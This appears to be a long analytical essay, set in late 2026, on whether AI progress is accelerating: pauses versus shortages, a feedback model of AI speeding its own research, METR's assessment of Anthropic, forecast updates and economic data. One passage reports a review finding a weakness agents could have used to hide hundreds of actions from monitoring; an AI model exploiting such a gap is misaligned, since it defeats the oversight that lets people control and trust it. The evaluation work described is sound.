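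Repeated pauses do change the slope. If a company released a model every six months and added a six-week pause to each cycle, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.4 months. That is within the range of 4.3 to 5.3 months from the bank forecasts, so a reader couldn't tell from the curve alone whether the company was short of money or being careful.

Holding back finished models has a larger effect on public charts. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models surpass every public system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never be released, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models. A chart of public models could flatten while progress inside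 the companies continued without slowing. That hasn't happened yet, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

### How to tell a limit from a choice

Four comparisons help to separate the two.

| What to check | If resources ran short | If companies chose to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and prices | Orders fall, or chips and loans get dearer, before progress slows | Companies keep buying equipment while training waits |
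| Unreleased models | They slow down along with public ones | They pull ahead if companies hold back releases |
| Other companies | Those with the same suppliers and lenders slow down too | They carry on, unless they have agreed to stop together |
| The end of the slowdown | The old pace returns when supply or funding improves | The old pace returns soon after the company resumes |

Developers may reach the agreement mentioned in the third row. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that they accept a shared limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. If they did, progress would slow everywhere at once, much as it would in a chip shortage, but the agreement would be public.

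Judged by money, Anthropic's delay looks like a choice, since the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. But it also notes that Anthropic's 26 October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

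Another possibility, raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, is that Anthropic has just finished pretraining one set of models and is using its chips for their later training. The gap would then be an ordinary part of the cycle. Financial reports can't settle this. That would require the company's training plans from before November and its records of how it used its chips afterwards.

Outside evaluators could do this if companies let them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, so METR is the obvious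 candidate to check the delay as well.

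## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Shortages and pauses can slow AI companies down, but AI systems may speed them up, because they now do part of the work of building their successors. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, growth could become faster than exponential. But AI could also speed research up once and leave it at the new pace, as other useful tools do. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart in the first year or so.

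### The feedback equation

The simplest model of this feedback is

dA/dt = c·A^p

In the equation dA/dt = c·A^p, A is the efficiency of AI software (as in Whitfill and colleagues' model), c sets the overall speed, and p sets how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate stays at c and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If p is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, but A never stops growing.

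Solving the equation shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of successive doublings, in months, when the first takes a year.

| Doubling | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
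| Fifth | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Months until A is infinite | Never | Never | 93 | 41 | 24 |

The equation has to fail before A becomes infinite, since a finite number of chips can't do an infinite amount of work. But it could hold for several doublings first, and small differences in p matter a great deal. If p is 1.2, the second doubling is only a month and a half shorter than the first, a difference few measurements of AI progress could detect, yet the curve still reaches infinity in under eight years.

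### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, examine what p would be if AI did all the research. They assume that the number of chips stays fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. The result depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

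Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress shows why r has to be above 1 for an explosion. With research effort R in place of experiment compute, it reads

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·R^λ

and r is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips do twice as much of it, so R is proportional to A. The right-hand side becomes A^(1−β+λ), which means that p = 1 + λ − β. That is greater than 1 exactly when r is.

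To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year and the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. This suggests that the first AI systems able to fully automate research could produce far better ones within months, without new chips.

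This method may overestimate r, because researchers also had more computing power for their experiments every year, which accounts for some of the progress. The 0.95 figure that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI relates software progress to experiment compute instead of researchers. If it also applied to automated researchers, growth would fall just short of exponential.

Limited compute for experiments can also lower p directly. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour L and experiment compute X, so that R = √(L·X). If automation multiplies labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, and p = 1 + λ/2 − β. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.75, the same returns to research (r = 1.5) can produce an explosion if only labour matters (p = 1.25) or a gradual slowdown if experiments matter equally (p = 0.875).

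Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In the example, if the number of experiments per chip grows with the square root of A, p rises to 1.06, just above the threshold. They make a similar argument about training time. Training a new generation of AI can take months, which would keep the doubling times in the table from shrinking below some minimum, but past improvements have shortened training runs too. Both workarounds are plausible, but there is little evidence that either would work at the speeds an explosion would need.

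### Evidence up to September 2026

Early evidence from inside AI companies came mostly from asking staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey of how employees used Claude was small and its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

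In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. The company also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026) estimated what that implied for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Under standard economic assumptions about how people combine coding with other work, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in all of his models. The result depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as one written before 2025. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

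In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure how quickly the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times.

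The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as aisnakeoil, disagreed with people who saw the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks needn't speed up progress. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write almost all of their code but release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task that anyone could write down. The top level of Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

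A small amount of work between tasks can greatly reduce the total speed-up. If AI does 90% of the work 12 times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the total speed-up is 5.7 times. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would be only 10 times. But research could still accelerate a lot before reaching a fixed limit like this, and one can't tell from Narayanan's precedent how close AI research is to the limit.

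Anthropic's own estimate that month was higher than the 1.35 in the example. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. It found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six weeks later METR found a larger effect. It estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so the baseline already contains most of the faster growth they brought.

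To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It is confident that growth in training compute didn't speed up. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the research. METR's interviewees said AI mainly helps as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

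Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal workplace polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

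A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling. She is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from software and from training compute. If software normally accounts for between half and two-thirds of it, and compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.
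2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is larger still. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

She notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12, but METR's doubts about the polls also apply to this comparison. The calculation also shows that much of the individual gain doesn't carry over to the company's overall pace. Under its second step, doubling the pace of software progress again would take four times as much labour, so a tenfold gain would have to become fortyfold, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

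The third step also provides a test of whether faster progress can last. The equation for algorithmic progress makes A's growth rate proportional to R^λ/A^β. If AI multiplied research effort by ten and the multiple then stayed at ten, the growth rate would jump at first. But A^β would also grow faster than before, which would gradually bring the growth rate back to its old level. Anthropic would stay ahead of its old path, but it would not keep the faster pace unless the help from AI kept growing.

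METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

The result also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

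### Why AI Futures moved its forecasts to 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure can be reproduced from METR's estimates. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding 80% of the extra pace instead gives 1.8 for METR's rounded factor of 2, and 1.72 for the 1.9 that METR measured on Anthropic's index. METR's range matters much more than the choice of method. At 1.3 times the old pace, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and at 3 times, about 2.4.

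A factor of 1.7 was very unlikely under the group's model. Even Kokotajlo's forecast from three months earlier, the most aggressive of those compared with the new estimate, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The new estimate is also five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, although AI's effect on research had been well behind that schedule in 2025.

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group now expects it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, but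 the group also compared several ways of extending the data.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
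| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the first row, progress at the recent pace would be enough to reach the milestone in 2027, without any compounding. Someone who doubts that the feedback will run away could therefore accept most of the change in the forecast, provided the recent pace lasts.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use staff estimates or Anthropic's ratings of its own work. The February date comes from keeping only the few model runs in which AI research took off unusually early. If the runs are drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, that means discarding at least 96% of them. The remaining runs may describe the real world, or the model may be wrong in a way that selecting runs can't fix. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the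 dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion. They tried to find out why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm answer.

### How strong the loop would have to be

In September, before METR's assessment came out, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

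The strength of the loop can be measured by how much further improvement each improvement causes. Suppose a 1% gain in software speeds up research enough to bring a further gain of s%, which brings another gain of s times that, and so on. The total gain, in percent, is 1 + s + s² + …, which equals 1/(1 − s) if s is below 1. At a strength of 0.5, the feedback doubles the pace of progress but doesn't keep accelerating it. At a strength of 1, the sum is infinite and the loop sustains itself without any growth in chips or staff, which corresponds to p = 1 in the feedback equation. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and would speed up software progress by 11% to 25%.

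METR's estimate implies a loop several times stronger than Naam thought. If AI makes total progress 1.7 times as fast, and software normally accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, software must be improving 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast. That gives a loop strength of 0.5 to 0.6. The loop would still need to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself.

This calculation assumes that the pace has settled at its new level. Any settled pace gives a strength below 1, so the result can't rule out a runaway loop. It does show that the pace can double without one. If the pace is still rising, as the growing productivity estimates from staff suggest, the loop could be stronger, and 0.5 to 0.6 would describe only one point in the rise.

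### What the redactions hide

The public version includes benchmark scores, so outsiders can partly check METR's estimate that progress has doubled. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so outsiders can't check that attribution. Zvi reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redacted material is the evidence that matters most for the feedback equation, because outsiders need it to estimate how much of the doubling came from the loop and whether experiments will hold p below 1.

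METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a serious reason, and it would be strongest if the hidden evidence does show what drives the speed-up. But the public can't infer what the cut material contained from the fact that Anthropic cut it.

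METR's researchers saw the evidence but disagreed among themselves on some points of interpretation, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies don't pay METR for its work, but they give it access and free use of their models.

METR has more freedom under a newer arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have almost the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and may ask only for narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. McCandlish says that the November assessment was separate from this programme. A second assessment under the October terms might make more of the evidence on causes public, although even METR wouldn't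 have access to information about model architecture.

### Telling a one-off speed-up from a compounding one

METR's comparison gives one rate from before October 2025 and one from after. Two rates are enough to calculate a value of p but not to test it, because a one-off speed-up would also give a value above 1. Later rates are needed to tell whether the pace keeps increasing. The table uses Anthropic's index, which rose about 15 points a year at the old pace and 29 at the recent pace. The last column assumes that the pace doubles every year from now on, which is milder than hyperbolic growth.

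| Time from now | Points gained if the old pace returns | Points gained if the new pace lasts | Points gained if the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17 |
| 1 year | 15 | 29 | 42 |
| 2 years | 30 | 58 | 126 |

Six months should be enough to notice a return to the old pace, but probably not to distinguish a lasting speed-up from a compounding one. Those two differ by less than 3 points after six months, and Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining could by itself cause a loss of just over 3 points. After a year they differ by 13 points. The comparison should subtract time lost to pauses and include results for unreleased models.

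Researchers' productivity gains from AI are worth tracking alongside the index. If their productivity doubles again while overall progress stays at twice its old rate, harder ideas or scarce experiments are absorbing the gain, and the feedback loop is weakening. If overall progress speeds up each time AI improves, without faster growth in chips or staff, the case for compounding becomes much stronger. Self-reports measure these gains poorly. Anthropic could instead give a new model to some research teams a few weeks before others and compare how long similar projects take, though the difference would be harder to detect if teams shared ideas.

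A one-off discovery at Anthropic would speed up only Anthropic, at least until others copied it, whereas feedback from AI should speed up any company with similarly capable models and enough chips to run them. OpenAI's index showed at most a hint of acceleration by September. An assessment of OpenAI with METR's level of access would help to show whether the doubling at Anthropic is a general effect of AI research tools.

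Finally, the speed-up would have to extend beyond tasks that a computer can check automatically. Choosing which experiments to run requires judgment, and Anthropic said in June that Claude was still much worse than people at this. If that gap remains, people will still set the pace of the part of research that AI can't do.

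## Whether the curve shows in real work and in the economy

The claim that AI has reached a level that matters is about work in general. Few people do AI research for a living, so even a doubling of its pace at Anthropic might not change much elsewhere. One threshold is whether AI can do a day's work unaided for less than a person's wage. On METR's tasks, the best systems reached a day's work in 2026. Records from AI companies, where staff use the newest models in their own jobs, give a first idea of whether the same is true of ordinary work.

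### Naam's comparison

On 21 November 2026, Naam compared two estimates of the 80% time horizon for the same models. One converts a model's ECI score into a horizon on METR's tasks. The other uses data on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI agents. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

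Naam also estimated that the best system available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are larger because the best system's benchmark horizon was roughly four times as long as those of the matched models. The remaining factor, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, is the gap between benchmarks and real work.

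Naam says the gap exists partly because benchmark tasks are tidy, and that it is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's data come from its researchers' everyday sessions with coding agents. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed much of the work that depends on judgment. OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

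The September figures counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in. People had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents finished on their own. If the same proportion still held in October, agents would have succeeded at more than 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks with or without help, compared with 35% on their own.

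The systems METR tests also work without help, but METR's task instructions are meant to be complete. A researcher's request may leave out something the researcher knows, and supplying it later counts as an intervention. Some of the failures therefore come from the request rather than the agent.

The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's rates of unaided success. The last two come from applying METR's formula to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

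| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure of 12. The table also suggests why he found such slow growth. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success. By October, doubling the length cut the odds by only 37%, so agents had improved most on the longer tasks. When the odds of success fall more slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is further below the 50% horizon.

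The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also well outside the range of these two rates, so small errors in them change it a lot. If the October rates had been 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 34 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen by only about a sixth. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate steadier, but until then the 50% horizon is the safer comparison. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, a gap that is smaller than 33-fold but still very large.

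Some of the rise in OpenAI's success rates may come from a shift toward easier tasks rather than from greater ability. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of an agent's work and code for running finished models made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agent.

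OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Its September post reported notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest rates. Changes in delegation could also make the rise look smaller than it is, because people give harder jobs to an agent they have come to trust. OpenAI could settle this by recalculating the October rates with the mix of tasks from March.

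### Three objections

Naam's addendum discusses three objections: the ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index matters because a doubling of the horizon has corresponded to anywhere from 3 to 5 ECI points. For a model 10 points above the last reliable reading, the converted horizon could be 4 to 10 times that reading. An error of that size, a factor of 2.5, would shrink the ratio of 33 but not bring it near 1. METR's November reading also suggests that the conversion isn't far off. An 80% horizon is typically 4 to 6 times shorter than a 50% one, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Naam's ratio of 33, applied to 12 minutes, gives 6.6 hours.

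A lead by Anthropic can't explain the matched ratios, which compare each company's models with themselves. But such a lead could mean that agents at Anthropic do better in real work than agents elsewhere. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, while Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though it says some parts of the work are becoming automated. Anthropic hasn't published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents do better. Google's report is also limited as evidence. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Zvi complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

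Impossible tasks could matter more. People have completed many of METR's tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible. The success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. For the horizon to reach 6.6 hours, agents would need to succeed at about 80% of the possible tasks in the longer group. They succeeded at 35% of all tasks in that group, so more than half would have to be impossible. Researchers who know their own systems well seem unlikely to request that many impossible tasks, though badly specified requests could add to the number.

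### How both trends can be true

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure hours differently. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer would need, and Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own staff would need, the same work could count as ten hours for METR and one hour for OpenAI. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

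Gradient Updates' *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that time horizons are very specific to their domain, which helps explain why so many tasks of an hour or even ten minutes still need a person. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still write their own.

A fixed gap of either kind would not slow growth in real work. If real work stayed 33 times behind the benchmarks, its horizon would follow the same exponential curve about five doublings later, a delay of a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. Growth is slower only if the ratio keeps rising. At 50% success, OpenAI's two rates imply that the real-work horizon doubles every five months, so the ratio would nearly double each year. That supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening, but more weakly than the 80% figures do, and the changing mix of tasks could account for the rise.

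Even if the horizons were identical, an employer's benefit would follow a different curve. Suppose a job takes a person six hours, checking the agent's result takes one hour, and the person has to start from scratch if the result is wrong.

| Agent's success rate | Person's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.2 hours | None; it costs 4% more |
| 35% | 4.9 hours | 18% |
| 80% | 2.2 hours | 63% |
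| 100% | 1 hour | 83% |

Delegating saves time once the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the length of the job, which is 17% here. OpenAI's agents would have passed that threshold between March and October on tasks of four to eight hours. If checking took two hours, the threshold would be 33% and they would barely have passed it. Kurzweil's argument needs this kind of threshold, which comes from the time spent checking rather than the shape of a curve. Past it, savings rise quickly and then level off, since someone still has to spend an hour checking. Time saved can therefore follow an S-curve even if the horizon grows exponentially.

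Work with many dependent steps needs much higher reliability. If a job has ten steps and nobody checks them along the way, 90% success on each step means 35% of jobs succeed, and 99% means 90% do. Marcus pointed out in May that there were no data at 95% or 99% success. Jobs with many steps would start to run unattended at those rates, so the usual 50% and 80% charts might not show a long delay or a sudden improvement.

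### Spending and revenue

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. At list prices, its median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, so growth between readings slowed from about 150% to about 60%. The threshold for the top tenth of users rose from $7,000 to $11,000 to $23,000, so growth there sped up. Three readings per group, with the two trends going in opposite directions, are too few to show the shape of a curve. They also measure an input to research rather than its results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday produce 3.1 times as much science, and that the company's computing power grew over the same months.

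Revenue is better evidence of value, because outsiders choose to pay it. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Exponential growth would produce nearly equal rates like these, but we would need a third year to say much about whether the rate is changing. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025, which is a doubling every 5.3 months, though this is based on a single year.

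Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If sales grow tenfold in a year, the year-end annualized figure is about 2.3 times the year's actual revenue, so a series that switches between the two can show a jump that never happened. Amodei's numbers also come from Anthropic itself. Audited accounts should provide a more reliable series now that the company has gone public.

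### Users and firms

In September, OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. These figures are unaudited, and because they cover only one date, they don't show how fast use is growing. With about 8 billion people alive, the number of users can double at most three more times. Use per person could grow further. OpenAI says people's daily interactions rise by about 50% between their first month and six months after they open an account.

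The share of firms that use AI has a ceiling too, and estimates of it vary widely. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau figure of about 17% of American firms for March 2026 and a figure of 88% from the consultancy McKinsey for November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of which are large. McKinsey's respondents come mostly from large corporations and are not a random sample. Because the samples differ so much, the gap between the two figures doesn't show that AI use fell between November and March.

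The Census figure can double at most two and a half times before it reaches 100%, and many of the firms it counts may use AI very little. The results of worker surveys vary widely with how they define use. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. The Pew Research Center found that 21% used it for at least some of their work. None of these figures alone can show whether adoption is speeding up.

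A longer series in the same article covers job advertisements. In the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, the share of advertisements that mention AI skills rose from 10% in 2021 to 31% in May 2026. The share grew by roughly 25% a year, doubling about every three years. Across all sectors, it is still only 7%. These figures measure what employers want, and they rise far more slowly than any benchmark curve.

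### Profits and productivity

Early trials of individual tasks found sizeable gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive and another in which programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. It also cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings, although many said AI had lowered costs in particular departments.

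Both results can be right, because the faster task is only part of an employee's week, and profits rise only if the firm sells more with the time saved or pays for fewer hours. The survey relies on firms' own reports and counts tiny and huge gains the same. It can show that profits were flat for most firms in 2025, but not how fast the gains were growing at the few that had them.

The most optimistic estimate for the whole economy comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who calculates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). If that pace lasted, output per hour would double in 26 years instead of 50, which would be remarkable for an economy but far slower than a doubling every few months.

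The figure also covers only one year and depends on employment data that have already been revised. The government first reported 584,000 new jobs for 2025, then cut the number to 181,000. The difference is about a quarter of a percent of American employment, so the revision alone adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson himself says that several more periods of growth are needed to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote the same month that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

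### Gains already visible in use

Mollick thinks people who use AI tools can already see the acceleration. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The run cost $251, or about $3 per hour of human work replaced even at the two-week estimate, so price is no obstacle to using AI for jobs like this one. In his own tests, Claude Fable worked for nine hours on software projects that he thinks would have taken a team more than a week.

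These are successes that someone chose to describe, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The range of 2 to 17 weeks is also wide, spanning about three doublings, or eleven months of progress at METR's latest pace. Mollick also writes that several measures of real work are improving faster than exponentially, a stronger claim than the data on time horizons can support.

His account of how the change feels holds up better. An organisation that made its AI plan before the winter of 2025 would have planned for a system that could do a couple of hours' work with many errors. A few months later, a single prompt could produce sixteen hours' worth. He argues that people experience a steady doubling "as a series of shocks" because they notice only when AI becomes good enough for something they care about. In the delegation example, too, an agent whose success rate rises from 13% to 35%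 turns from a nuisance into a help, although progress has stayed on the same curve.

Researchers at OpenAI value their agents. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave median answers of 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The choices were hypothetical and the respondents build the product, but answers this high still suggest that the agents help them.

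### The case for a lag

Economists have a standard explanation for why a powerful technology can be slow to show up in the statistics. Firms first have to buy equipment, train people and reorganise their work. If a firm with 100 employees moves five of them to a project that will pay off later, its output per employee falls by about 5% in the meantime, even if the project is going well. When the project pays off, productivity rises above its old level, so the graph looks like a J. Brynjolfsson believes the United States left the dip in 2025 and has entered what he calls the harvest phase.

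Electric motors followed a similar path. Baily and colleagues explain that factories once drove their machines with belts from a central engine. Replacing the belts with electric motors saved some energy, but firms gained more by rearranging their factories, which they could do because machines no longer had to stand where the belts could reach them.

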